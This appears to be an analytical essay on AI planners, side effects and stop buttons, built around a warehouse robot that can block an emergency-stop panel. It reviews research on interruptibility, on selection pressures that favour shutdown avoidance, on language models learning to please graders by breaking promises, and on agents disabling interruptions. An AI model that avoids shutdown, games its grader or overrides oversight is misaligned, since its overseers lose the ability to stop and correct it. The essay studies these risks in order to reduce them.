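Klassen and colleagues define a side effect as any real-world change that results from carrying out a plan and is not explicitly part of the goal, even if the change is harmless or welcome. A companion paper, *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022), instead counts changes to the planner's modelled state and proposes planners that minimize the number of these changes.

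In the crate task, the number of side effects depends on the definition. In the original files, which record the crate's position with `crate-at`, parking in cell A has five side effects: the robot is no longer at the dock, it is now in cell A, it no longer holds the crate, the crate is in cell A, and cell A is no longer free. Parking in cell B has the corresponding five. A planner that minimised the count would therefore still treat the plans as equal. Blocking the panel is a sixth side effect of using cell A, but only under the real-world definition.

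The position paper lists six ways in which a goal comes to omit something that people care about:

- The person writing the goal does not realise that the side effect can happen. Someone who asks a robot to cross a room may not think about the vase in its path.
- The person misunderstands what a term in the model refers to, such as how small an object must be to count as `small`.
- The model has a suitable term, but the person does not know about it.
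- The model has no term for the side effect, so the person cannot directly make avoiding it part of the goal.
- The model wrongly shows the side effect as impossible, and the person relies on that.
- The person expects the planner to fill in the rest with common sense, as another human would.

The missing term is the crate planner's problem.

Adding a term does not help if the model's dynamics are wrong. Suppose the modeller adds a fluent for whether operators can reach the panel and makes it part of the goal, but forgets to specify that a crate in cell A makes it false. PDDL leaves unlisted facts unchanged, so the panel stays reachable in the model even with a crate in cell A, and the planner can return a plan that is valid in the model but blocks the panel in the building.

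Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2021) say in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* that omissions from descriptions of actions are unavoidable. They cite two old problems. Nobody can list everything that must be true for an action to work (the qualification problem) or all of its indirect effects (the ramification problem). A self-driving car that minimises travel time may drive through puddles at full speed and soak pedestrians. A robot vacuum cleaner in Florida ran over animal faeces and kept cleaning, spreading the mess around the house.

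Testing does not always expose such gaps, because people may use a machine in different places from where they test it. In South Korea, a vacuum cleaner caught the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor. Saisubramanian and colleagues say this problem emerged only once people in Asia were using the machines.

### Plans that a program only displays

Karnofsky's proposed tool would display its plans and leave people to carry them out. The plans would still affect the world through the people who read them. If the crate planner prints its plan and a worker follows it, the crate ends up in front of the panel, just as it did when a robot carried it.

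In a 2012 reply to Karnofsky, Yudkowsky considered a much more capable tool, whose plans people could not check. It might recommend a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, even though no one could work out how the protein would fold. After a few such answers, users would ask for plans they could understand. The program would need a way to compare explanations, such as predicting how each would change the user's beliefs. It would then be choosing its output for its effect on a person.

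A commenter's example, which Yudkowsky quotes in simplified form, shows how this could go wrong. Somebody asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program replies that they will certainly die of it soon, because it has predicted that anyone who reads this reply will end their own life. This gets rid of the disease at no cost. A program that scored only the accuracy of the reader's beliefs might accept this answer, and one that scored only the outcome might mislead the reader whenever doing so produced a better result.

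Stuart Armstrong describes a related kind of selection in *Tools versus agents*. If people following a plan were told to kill one named person after another, they would become suspicious and stop, so the plan would fail. A tool that scores plans by their predicted results would therefore favour plans that nobody will stop, including some that people cannot resist. One commenter replied that this assumes an opaque program, whereas many planning systems let people inspect how they reach their results. Another proposed a theorem prover that has information only about some axioms, a target statement, an ideal computer and its own source code, and that resets after each problem. The commenter argued that this prover could not work out from that information what the outside world is like.

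The theorem prover and the crate planner have the same protection. Producing the fatal prognosis or the irresistible plan requires predicting how the reader will react, and neither program does this. A confined planner can therefore mislead its reader only by accident, which is an advantage over the tool Karnofsky imagined.

A person reading the plan can also supply knowledge the model lacks. Klassen and colleagues' position paper discusses a planner that offers several different plans, so that a user who knows about effects missing from the model can choose one that avoids them. A worker who sees both crate plans and knows where the panel is will pick cell B. But the same worker would probably miss the relevant movement in a schedule of a thousand crate movements.

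A planner's model can also omit the planner's own hardware. In his reply, Yudkowsky mentions AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical specification of an ideal agent, which draws a boundary between the agent and its environment. He points out that such an agent may drop an anvil on its own head because it doesn't consider damage to itself as a possible outcome. If the computer running the crate planner stood in cell B, the robot might put a crate on it. A planner with no term for its hardware has no reason to protect that hardware from the operators or from its own plans.

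### Accidents and aims

Defenders of confinement can accept all this and reply that unmodelled effects are accidents. The search never ranks a plan higher because it blocks the panel, so blocked panels should be rarer than with a planner whose search does. And since the search doesn't select for hiding a blocked panel, people should find one easily.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, argue that this defence, removing an agent's incentive to influence something, makes the agent safe only if that thing is stable. They call part of the world stable if actions not intended to cause harm there are unlikely to do so, and manipulable if deliberate action can easily cause harm there. Their example of something both stable and manipulable is a puzzle box, which survives fumbling, or even use as a mallet, but opens easily under the right pressure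 in the right places. Similarly, making somebody type "Delete my_repo" before a program deletes their files protects against slips but not against an intruder.

One of their experiments supports the defence. An agent has to fetch an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent does so every time. An agent trained to disregard its own effect on the person's position takes the long path. If one action in ten is random, this agent sometimes pushes the person in by accident and then takes the short path because it is open. It still causes harm without aiming to, but much less often than the ordinary agent does.

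The other experiment is less encouraging. It simulates a service that recommends articles to users, who become more interested in whatever topics they see. Removing the incentive to change users' preferences slowed their drift but did not stop it. Even random recommendations caused some drift. Preferences also drifted faster when users saw the same topic more often, which is what happens when recommendations are accurate, so doing the task well is enough to cause the side effect in a system like this.

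Accidental effects can also be systematic. In *Counterfactual control incentives*, Armstrong and Gorman (2021) study programs whose designers have removed the incentive to influence something, such as a player's opinion of the items on sale in a game. They argue that if a program's score is statistically related to the thing, the program can still learn to behave as if it were deliberately manipulating it.

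A planner with a fixed model can do much the same. Suppose a company has 100 warehouses with two cells each, and in 80 of them electricians have put the stop panel next to the cell nearer the dock, because people come in there. The planner always uses the nearer cell because the trip is shorter, so it blocks 80 panels without taking them into account. A robot that picked a cell at random would block about 50, and a planner that aimed to block panels would block all 100. The first planner's result is therefore closer to sabotage than to chance.

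### What strong optimisation does to things outside the model

Better search can make unmodelled effects worse. In *Tools versus agents*, Armstrong warns that anything missing from an objective will be "ruthlessly suppressed". This does not follow for every objective, since an agent parking one crate would suppress very little. The warning is more plausible when the omitted thing competes with the goal for space, time or energy.

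Suppose the warehouse has 100 storage cells, all listed as free, and the operators' route to the panel crosses three of them. If crates were placed in cells at random, the chance that all three stayed clear would be 73% with 10 crates and 21% with 40. If the goal is to store as many crates as possible, a perfect planner fills all 100 cells and always blocks the route, while a weak planner that finds room for only 90 might leave it open by luck. Neither planner represents the route, and the invariance proof holds for both.

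The defence therefore needs a limit on the goal as well as on the vocabulary. An agent asked for 10 crates leaves a lot of the floor alone however good its search is, but one asked for as many crates as possible uses every cell that somebody forgot to reserve.

### Whether people notice

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) provides some evidence on how often language models that use software tools make unintended changes. It gave 11 models 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. One task was to reply to a customer's email about an outage, and an agent that also commented on a linked internal ticket exceeded its authority. The agents made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the goal. Many of these changes occurred in tasks with ambiguous instructions. In the other tasks, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorised change.

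These language models are not confined planners. The tasks also contained deliberate traps, so ordinary office work might produce lower rates. The study counted breaches of permission and did not measure harm. It does show that benign requests can lead to unrequested changes fairly often, and that checking only whether the agent finished the task will miss them.

*VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) uses the term "harmful success" for cases in which an agent with access to a computer completes a harmless request but also does harm, such as deleting unrelated files. Apparent success may reassure users, so they do not look for damage. Saisubramanian and colleagues likewise consider side effects difficult to identify during design when they do not interfere with the task. The crate is an extreme case because runs succeed more often with the panel blocked, so a manager comparing success rates would prefer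 the file that blocks it.

How soon people notice depends on how often they need what the plan has damaged. If operators want to press stop in 10% of runs, the chance that nobody has tried after 22 runs is 0.9²² ≈ 10%. They will probably discover the crate within a few weeks of ordinary work, and the planner will not respond by hiding the next one. If the crate blocks a fire exit that people need once in ten years, they may not discover it until there is a fire.

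The claim that accidents are easier to correct is therefore much better supported than the claim that people will notice them in time. Regular inspections help, since a blocked exit looks the same to an inspector whether or not the planner meant to block it. But an inspector has to know what to inspect, and the modeller lacked much the same knowledge.

### Giving the planner a way to foresee harm

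A planner can account for something only if its model includes it. In *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, a robot truck drives across a grid to a factory, leaking oil in every cell it touches. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to wash its hands in a fountain. Neither animal can enter an oily cell, so if the truck takes the direct route, it cuts them off from all three places.

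The truck can clean up to three cells. A planner that minimises the number of goals it puts out of other agents' reach finds a plan that cleans a few cells on the way, leaving only one of the three places out of reach. This works because the researchers wrote fluents for oil into the file, along with the animals' possible goals. Without the oil fluents, the planner would have no reason to clean anything and could not distinguish the two plans by their effect on the animals.

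For more complicated settings, developers are trying learned models that forecast the consequences of an action before the agent takes it. *Outcome-Aware Agents* (Madapathi, 2026) tested several in artificial systems whose true equations were known. A planner used each learned model to simulate candidate actions three steps ahead and rejected those that looked unsafe. Madapathi scored the planners on a scale where 0 is the violation rate of a planner given the true equations and 1 is the rate of a planner that assumes its actions change nothing. The best design, which learned separately how each variable depends on the others, scored 0.25 in systems of ten variables and 0.41 in systems of twenty. The best general-purpose alternatives scored 0.31 and 0.53, though the difference in the ten-variable systems was within the noise.

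A confined planner treats anything its model omits as the planner that scores 1 does, so even an imperfect forecast can remove much of the avoidable harm. But the forecasts were made under nearly ideal conditions, with few variables, all observed. The best design's scores improved only to 0.24 and 0.34 when it was given the correct map of which variables affect which others. Madapathi also withdrew an earlier claim of a 36-fold safety improvement because the original test involved no indirect effects.

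Results for language models are mixed. *SafePred* (2026) reports that a guardrail that predicts consequences recognises long-term risks better than one that only reacts to the current step, though its reasoning and the safety policy it receives limit how well it works. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, used such a guardrail to check four language models' actions before they were carried out. In office-style tasks, all four models kept to their permissions better. GPT-5.6 Terra's score for this rose from 72.5 to 78.3 out of 100, while its task-completion score fell from 89.8 to 85.2. In simulated household tasks, the share of runs confirmed as both successful and safe rose from 20% to 33% for one model and fell from 28% to 21% for another.

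Forecasts also became less reliable further ahead, where side effects are easiest to overlook. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the forecasts for one language model with irrelevant text, its safety score rose by another 3.5 points and its task completion fell by 10.5. Some of the apparent benefit of foresight may therefore come from interrupting the agent so often that it does less.

### The dilemma of adding the panel

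The obvious repair for the crate planner is a fluent for whether operators can reach the panel, which is true at the start. Parking in cell A makes it false:

```
(:action park-in-a
  :precondition (and (holding crate1) (robot-at cell-a)
                     (free cell-a))
  :effect (and (parked crate1) (crate-at crate1 cell-a)
               (not (holding crate1))
               (not (free cell-a))
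               (not (panel-reachable))))
```

If the goal becomes `(and (parked crate1) (panel-reachable))`, the only valid plan uses cell B. But adding the `panel-reachable` fluent to the file breaks premise 2 of the argument for confinement, because the planner can now plan about the panel. A planner with a different goal could use the fluent to block the panel on purpose, whereas the planner without it blocks the panel by accident.

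The danger depends on what else the model contains. Farquhar and colleagues restate a theorem from Everitt and colleagues' work on incentives, which says that an agent can have an instrumental reason to control something only if its model contains a causal chain from its action, through that thing, to its score. The planner therefore has no such reason to control a fluent that its actions can change but that has no effect on success.

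| What the model contains | Goal | Cell chosen |
|---|---|---|
| No panel | Park the crate | Either |
| The panel, but no presses | Park the crate | Either |
| The panel, but no presses | Park the crate and keep the panel reachable | B |
| The panel, and presses in 10% of runs when it is reachable | Maximise the probability of parking the crate | A |
| The same | Maximise that probability, but never block the panel | B |

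The modeller can therefore avoid most of the dilemma by describing how the robot affects the panel but not how the panel affects the robot. The planner will then overestimate its chance of success, because its model leaves out the possibility that someone will stop it.

If the model must include presses, the modeller needs something to outweigh the advantage of blocking the panel. As with the batteries, a penalty works only if it is large enough relative to the reward for success. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe a method that puts the task first and lets the planner give up to a fixed amount of its score to reduce side effects. The planner could choose cell B if allowed to give up 0.10 in probability of success, but not if allowed only 0.05. The researchers say the method is unsuitable when the side effect is critical to safety.

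A hard constraint does not depend on these amounts. In *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions*, Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) study planners that must keep a given condition false throughout the plan. With their techniques, the planner learns during the search which states inevitably lead to the forbidden condition, so it can abandon those branches early. If the condition is "the panel is blocked", the planner rejects any plan that blocks the panel, however large the reward for parking crates. If every route to the goal blocks the panel, it reports that there is no plan.

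The constraint forbids only what its wording describes. Suppose there is a third cell, C, on the operators' usual route. A crate there leaves the panel reachable but forces a detour, and presses fall from 10% to 4% of runs. Cell C is then worth 0.96 × 0.95 = 0.912, compared with 0.855 for cell B, so a planner whose model includes presses will choose C. The constraint has removed one way of avoiding a stop, but the planner still has a reason to look for others. A planner whose model omits presses would value B and C equally.

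The wording of a rule also matters when other people can act. In *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, Klassen and colleagues quote a warning that an agent penalised for any change to its surroundings will also resist changes that others make. Classical planning hides this problem because its models contain no other actors. In a model that includes them, a rule that the panel must stay reachable could give the robot a reason to obstruct an operator who wants to leave a trolley there, while a rule that the robot must never put a crate in cell A gives it no such reason.

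The modeller can impose that second rule without mentioning the panel, by deleting `(free cell-a)` from the original problem file. The planner stays representationally confined, and the panel stays clear because the modeller knew where it was. This works only while the floor plan stays the same. If the electrician moves the panel to the wall behind cell B and nobody edits the file, the planner can still use only cell B, so every run will block the panel.

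## When results from the world feed back into the planner

A rule that keeps crates out of cell A is right only until the panel moves, so people have to keep revising a planner's files for as long as they use it. The invariance proof shows that the panel cannot influence the plan while the program and the files stay the same, so it does not cover those revisions. If either changes in response to the results of earlier runs, the panel can influence later plans, because it influences which runs succeed.

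Let θₖ stand for everything about the planner that can change between runs, including its supplied model and its search settings, and let U be the person or program that makes the changes. Run k then has two steps:

planₖ = F(θₖ, G)

θₖ₊₁ = U(θₖ, resultₖ)

Moving the panel just before run k does not alter planₖ, so each run is confined. But the move can alter resultₖ, which can alter θₖ₊₁ and the next plan. Everitt and colleagues' definition of a response requires a causal chain from the panel to the decision, and this is one, so the series of runs is not confined.

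In the crate task, plans through cell A succeed 95% of the time and plans through cell B 85.5%, because operators can stop the robot only when cell A is clear. Anything that favours successful plans therefore also favours plans through cell A.

### How results reach the next plan

Results most commonly reach the planner through replanning. When an action fails, the robot's control program sends the planner a new starting state and asks for another plan. Suppose the control program treats a failed run as a fault in the cell, so it removes that cell from the list of free cells and puts it back only when a run in the other cell fails. The planner then uses one cell until a run there fails. It leaves cell A after 5% of runs and cell B after 14.5%, so in the long run it uses cell A 0.145 / (0.145 + 0.05) = 74% of the time. If nobody ever pressed stop, the share would be half. The planner uses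 cell A more even though the control program keeps no statistics and never compares the cells.

People also repair the supplied model. The second warehouse file, with its fact `ready`, was one such repair, but a much smaller change has the same effect. Suppose a modeller sets the cost of each cell to the average number of attempts needed to park a crate there, which is 1/0.95 = 1.05 for cell A and 1/0.855 = 1.17 for cell B. A classical planner that minimises cost will then always use cell A. The test for terms that play the role of shutdown would find nothing in this file, because it examines facts and the panel's influence is in a number.

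Tuning can change the program without changing the files. Planners have settings, such as the order in which they generate states, and developers often use another program to try different settings and keep the best. The two crate plans tie, so the order determines which cell the robot uses. A tuner that scores each order by real successes will select the one that generates cell A first.

Developers can have the same effect just by choosing between finished versions. Suppose a company runs many versions of the planner, half of which happen to use cell A and half cell B, and in each round it gives every version a share of the warehouses in proportion to its successes. The ratio of cell A versions to cell B versions grows by a factor of 0.95/0.855 = 1.11 per round, so after 22 rounds it is about ten to one. This happens even if the developers never look at where the crates go. It also happens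 with counterfactual planners, because a version that plans as if a press did nothing still fails in real runs when somebody presses.

If the electrician moves the panel behind cell B, the success rates swap and all four processes start moving crates to cell B. Under Kenton and colleagues' definition, the planner is an agent with respect to the panel only when taken together with the process that revises it.

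### How many runs it takes

After n runs in each cell, the difference between the two observed success rates will be around 9.5 percentage points, with a standard deviation of √(0.1715/n), where 0.1715 is 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.855 × 0.145. Statisticians commonly accept a 5% chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist and ask for an 80% chance of finding one that does. By that standard, telling the cells apart takes

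n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.1715 / 0.095² ≈ 149

runs in each cell, or about 300 altogether. A robot that parks ten crates a day gets there in a month, and a fleet of 100 such robots in identical warehouses in less than a day. A tuner that simply keeps whichever cell is ahead needs much less evidence. After about 31 runs in each cell, it will pick cell A nine times out of ten.

Operators have a good chance of noticing the blocked panel first. They want to press stop in 10% of runs, so during 149 runs in cell A they would find the panel blocked about 15 times. Their chances would be even better if they wanted to press stop in only 1% of runs, because the tuner would then need about 9,000 runs in each cell, and operators would find the panel blocked about 90 times along the way. A single warehouse is therefore unlikely to drift far before somebody complains.

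Pooling results from many warehouses weakens this protection. If 100 warehouses share those 9,000 runs, each records less than one blocked press on average, and someone has to combine the reports. Pooling is normal when one computer controls a fleet. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that interruptions can change the joint policy a server learns for all the agents it controls.

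### Selection without representation

*The Evolved Radio* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes the best-known physical example, an attempt to evolve an electronic circuit that oscillates 25,000 times a second. An evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly keeps and recombines the best of many designs, connected ten transistors through a grid of programmable switches. A computer scored each design by building it on the board and measuring its output. Ten of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1% of the target frequency.

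Some circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They used tracks on the circuit board as an aerial and amplified radio signals from nearby PCs. Those signals were steady enough over the two milliseconds of measurement to pass for a good output. Other circuits stopped working when somebody unplugged an oscilloscope, or a soldering iron on a nearby bench.

Nothing in the transistors or the scoring formula involved radios. The formula made the shortcut easier because it rewarded a strong output, even if it was noise. Layzell had found that evolution never got started without this reward. But the PCs could affect the result only because the scores came from the real laboratory.

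Selection can adjust much less in a planner. The evolutionary algorithm could wire the board in an enormous number of ways, whereas the tuner in the crate task can only decide which cell comes first. A feedback process can store only as much about the world as its adjustable parts can hold, so a planner with few settings will pick up few facts that its modeller left out. In the crate task, however, one binary setting is enough to block the panel.

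Software experiments have isolated the effect of selecting between learners. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) built a game in which a learner repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect, playing against its own previous choice. Cooperating lowers the current reward by half a point and raises the next one by a full point. The learner optimizes only its current reward, so it should defect, and it almost always did when trained alone.

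The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many learners side by side and regularly overwrites the weakest fifth with copies of the strongest fifth. With large populations, the learners often cooperated. The rewards had not changed, and each learner still learned only from its current reward. But learners that happened to cooperate later benefited from having done so, and selection copied them. A company that keeps the best versions of its confined planners selects among them much as this process selected among short-sighted learners.

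The effect was stronger with larger populations and more frequent selection, so the risk is lower for a company that compares three versions once a year. In a simulated news service, population-based training made 20 recommendation programs more accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests change faster and further. Krueger and colleagues found this extra change only in programs that were more than 60% accurate.

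### Learning algorithms that count interruptions

Some but not all learning algorithms count an interruption against the action that led to it. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) introduces the problem with the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, people shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. The average reward for going outside falls to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although nobody wanted to discourage it from going out.

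"Safely Interruptible Agents" (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) calls an agent safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, it ends up choosing as if nobody would interrupt it again. The paper proves that Q-learning has this property, because its update for an action doesn't depend on which next action a supervisor forces. Sarsa, a similar algorithm, does not have it, because it updates its estimate for an action using the value of the next action the agent took, even if a supervisor forced that next action.

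In one of their examples, Sarsa's rule leads an agent to avoid people who might interrupt it. The agent can earn 0.9 per step where nobody interrupts it, or 1 per step by moving to a place where people may. Each reward counts half as much as the one before. Without interruptions, moving is worth 2 and staying is worth 1.8. If people interrupt at least half the time, moving is worth less than 1.75, so the agent stays and gives up a tenth of the reward it could have earned. Orseau and Armstrong repaired Sarsa by having it update from an action it would have chosen itself, not the one people imposed.

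If people always interrupt an agent in some situation, it never learns what it could have done there, so the proofs behind the guarantee let the stop button fail occasionally and require the failures to become rarer over time. In one schedule, the button fails with probability c/log t after t steps, where c is a constant no greater than 1. With c = 1, about 7% of presses would still fail after a million steps. A smaller c makes failures rarer but gives the agent less chance to explore.

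In the crate example, Q-learning removes the bias only if the robot's log records a button press as a forced "do nothing" action, not just as a failed run.

Orseau and Armstrong were unsure whether all algorithms, such as those that search directly for a good policy, could be fixed so easily. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, includes one where an agent has a 50% chance of being interrupted on its way to the goal and can step on a button that prevents the interruption. The agent earns the most reward by using the button. The paper lists policy-gradient methods among those that are not safely interruptible, although a simple modification sometimes helps. Developers mostly use policy-gradient methods when they train language models by reinforcement learning.

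### What reinforcement learning selects for in language models

During reinforcement learning, a grader scores a language model's outputs, and training strengthens whatever tendencies led to high scores. The crate tuner can favour blocking the panel without any part of the system representing the panel. A language model, however, may already contain a good deal of information about graders, so training can also strengthen its use of that information.

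*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tested for this by training two copies of a language model on made-up documents with opposite claims about what its grader rewards. If the copies then behave differently, their behaviour depends on what they believe about the grader. The models tested were versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. In one task, the model has promised a supervisor to be honest and can complete the task only by breaking the promise. A late version broke it 87% of the time if the documents said the grader rewards completing the task, and 9% if they said it rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

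The researchers point out that ordinary training may not correct this, since a system that correctly guesses what the grader will reward scores as well as one that shares its developers' goals. They also suggest that more training could make it worse, because pleasing the grader works in almost any environment. The toy model in *Physics of RL* similarly predicts that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a way to measure which training pressures make a given trait more common. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* suggests that an AI might want to be deployed rather than rewarded, a trait that developers could favour when they choose which versions to keep.

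The evidence so far is mixed. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open language model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't produce reward-seeking in every language model. None of these experiments involved an off switch, so they support the general mechanism more than the worry about shutdown.

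Selection can also benefit people. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, rewarded beneficial traits in realistic scenarios and found improvements on dozens of tests, including in areas the training did not cover. In the warehouse, a penalty of more than 0.095 for blocking the panel would make the tuner prefer cell B, if somebody knew to measure the blocking.

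### Freezing the planner

Developers can cut off all of this feedback by freezing the planner, its files and any record the control program keeps between runs. The invariance proof then covers the whole series of runs. But freezing preserves whatever the planner has already learned, so a planner frozen after tuning will keep parking in cell A. Even a planner frozen before its first run may block the panel by accident.

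A frozen planner also repeats its mistakes. If a new shelf makes cell B unusable, the planner will keep sending crates there until somebody edits the file, and an edit based on which runs failed starts the feedback again. The commenter who defended tools like A* advised doing trial runs until people trust the supplied model. This advice has the same problem if people try several files and keep the one with the best record, because the trial runs then select for a blocked panel. To avoid this, they would have to use the trials to look for specific errors in the file and explain each one before correcting it.

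### Scoring plans only inside the model

Tuning can continue safely if the scores come from the supplied model. In the original warehouse files, both crate plans succeed every time at the same cost, so the tuner no longer favors either cell.

Bird and Layzell explain why this works, although they regard it as a drawback. Whoever writes a simulation includes only the parts of the environment that seem relevant, so nothing else can affect the thing being tested. A circuit evolved in a simulation without radio waves cannot become a radio, and it may also fail to become an oscillator. Bird and Layzell simulated their successful circuits with all the stray electrical effects they expected in the real ones, and the simulated circuits did not oscillate.

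The drawback for the warehouse is similar. A tuner that works inside the model can make the search faster, but it will never detect that the floor in cell A is uneven. Developers will be tempted to improve the simulation by taking its failure rates from real logs. That brings the 85.5% and 95% figures into the model, and the tuner will favor cell A again.

### Leaving out interrupted runs

Developers who want to learn from real runs can discard those that somebody stopped. *Enter the Matrix* mentions a similar idea, turning off learning when somebody presses the button. Operators stop 100 of 1,000 runs through cell B, and 855 of the other 900 succeed. That 95% success rate matches cell A's, so the bias disappears.

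This calculation assumes that presses are unrelated to failure. As with the slipping crate, cell B looks better than it is if operators press because they have seen something go wrong. If they stop 10 runs in every 100, including 4 of the 5 that were going to fail, the remaining 90 contain one failure. Cell B looks worse than it is if operators stop only runs that would have succeeded, perhaps because they save maintenance for quiet periods when little goes wrong.

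| What the tuner counts | Cell A | Cell B | Cell it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| All real runs | 95% | 85.5% | A |
| Results in the original supplied model | 100% | 100% | Neither |
| Uninterrupted runs, with presses unrelated to failure | 95% | 95% | Neither |
| Uninterrupted runs, if operators catch four failures in five | 95% | 98.9% | B |
| Uninterrupted runs, if operators stop only good runs | 95% | 94.4% | A |

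The last row is the worst case for the panel when operators stop 10% of runs. The difference there is so small that a tuner would need about 25,000 runs in each cell to establish it. Leaving out interrupted runs therefore works well in this example, though not perfectly.

A preference for cell B is harmless here, but the same error could be harmful elsewhere. *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias* gives an example with two actions worth 1/2 and 1/3, ignoring a discount for delay. The action worth 1/3 sometimes leads to a state where people always interrupt. Deleting those episodes makes it appear to be worth 2/3, so the agent prefers it and people have to interrupt more often.

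The remedy also requires a log that records who or what stopped each run. The logs behind the second warehouse file lacked this information, so discarding every run in which the robot became disabled would have hidden real breakdowns as well as presses.

In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025) propose a related idea, which is to train agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length, so that they never prefer a longer run to a shorter one. A crate tuner that followed this rule would compare completed runs only with other completed runs. It would have no preference between the cells if presses were unrelated to failure, but it would make the same errors as before if they were related.

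Moving planners between warehouses helps less. Krueger and colleagues rotated their learners through copies of the environment, so the benefit of one learner's cooperation went to the next learner. This nearly eliminated cooperation in most versions of the simple game, but did not work well in the simulated news service. In the crate task, a planner that blocks the panel benefits during the same run, before anyone can move the planner. Rotation would help only if the crate stayed in front of the panel and protected later runs.

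Leaving out data is also less reliable for language models than for a tuner that counts successes. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) found that filtering the example answers used to train a version of Google's Gemini often worked surprisingly poorly at removing unwanted behaviour. For two behaviours, confusion about dates and blackmail in a contrived test, dropping a small set of prompts made no difference, but having a different language model write the answers to those prompts removed the behaviour. The remaining answers apparently carried traces of the language model that wrote them, and the researchers could not tell which examples were responsible.

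## What language models bring to a supplied model

Freezing a classical planner fixes a search program and two files, all of which a person can read. Freezing a language model also fixes its parameters, the billions of numbers adjusted in training, including any information they encode about warehouses and emergency stops. Premise 1, that the output depends only on the supplied model and the goal, is therefore doubtful for a language model from its first run.

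The invariance proof does not rule out a language model using knowledge that is missing from the supplied model. A language model with parameters θ produces the plan F_θ(M, G). Moving the panel after training still cannot change this plan while the files stay the same. But the proof compares worlds that share the same θ, and θ can contain general knowledge that holds in all of them. In the company with 100 warehouses, 80 had the stop panel next to the cell nearer the dock. A short search program has nowhere to store such a pattern, but a language model could have learned it from building manuals. It could then guess where the panel is in a warehouse it has no information about, and use the guess to choose a cell.

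### Three grades of leakage

Leakage is the influence of outside knowledge on the choice of plan. In its mildest form, familiar names help guide the search. "Put down" and "holding" appear together many thousands of times in a language model's training text, so the language model tries sensible actions early. This affects whether it finds a plan, but the plan still has to follow the rules in the file.

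The problem is more serious if a language model follows remembered rules instead of the stated ones. For example, it might write a plan that leaves the crate at the loading dock because real docks usually have room for one, even though the crate file does not allow it.

The most serious form is choosing a plan for reasons from outside the task. Both crate plans follow the file exactly, but a language model could pick the one that uses cell A because a crate there keeps people away from the emergency stop. That would contradict step 3 of the argument for confinement. Hints and remembered rules also violate premise 1, but they give the planner no reason to choose a plan for its effect on the emergency stop.

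### Changing the names

A classical planner ignores what names mean, so researchers can change the names without changing the task and see how much a language model relied on them.

The best-known early test used Blocksworld, a standard task in which a robot arm stacks blocks. *AlgoPilot* (2026) describes a variant called Mystery Blocksworld, which replaces the usual names with words such as "attack", "succumb" and "overcome", so that only the preconditions and effects show what each action does. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) summarizes early results in which language models' plans often looked plausible but failed validation, especially when the names were unfamiliar. Some early models could not solve any of the renamed tasks.

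Corrêa and colleagues repeated the test with stronger language models and harder tasks. They took eight domains from the 2023 planning competition, including Blocksworld, an elevator, a set of planetary rovers and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. They generated 45 new tasks for each domain, 360 in all, so that the language models could not have seen the answers in training. Some of the Blocksworld tasks had hundreds of blocks, compared with at most five in the usual test suite. The researchers then made a copy of every task in which random strings replaced the names of all actions, predicates and objects. Each language model had one attempt per task.

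| System | Solved with original names | Solved with random strings | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | −12% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |
| Scorpion Maidu, a classical planner | 234 | 234 | None |

The rules and goals were identical in both copies, so the language models must have been getting some help from the names. Gemini 3.1 Pro needed the least help, though it wrote much longer reasoning for the renamed tasks. Its drop of 14 tasks may also be partly luck, since it solved four more tasks in the Transport domain with the random strings than with the original names.

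Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning shows that it often recognised a domain without the names. It consistently identified Blocksworld, Sokoban, Transport and Floortile (a floor-painting domain) from their structure, but never the other four. Without the names, it solved seven fewer tasks in each group, falling from 104 to 97 in the recognised domains and from 141 to 134 in the others. If recognition explained its success, the drop should have been smaller in the recognised domains, so it can apparently plan quite well from structure alone. Recognition is still a concern for confinement, because a language model that recognises a warehouse can draw on what it has learned about warehouses, even if every name in the file is gibberish.

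Renaming could also lower scores because strange strings are harder to keep track of. A small pilot in *INDUCTION* (2026) suggests that this effect is modest. It swapped one set of meaningless names for another in 30 logic tasks, for example "Foo" for "P". GPT-5.2 went from 20 correct answers to 22, and Gemini 3 went from 12 to 10.

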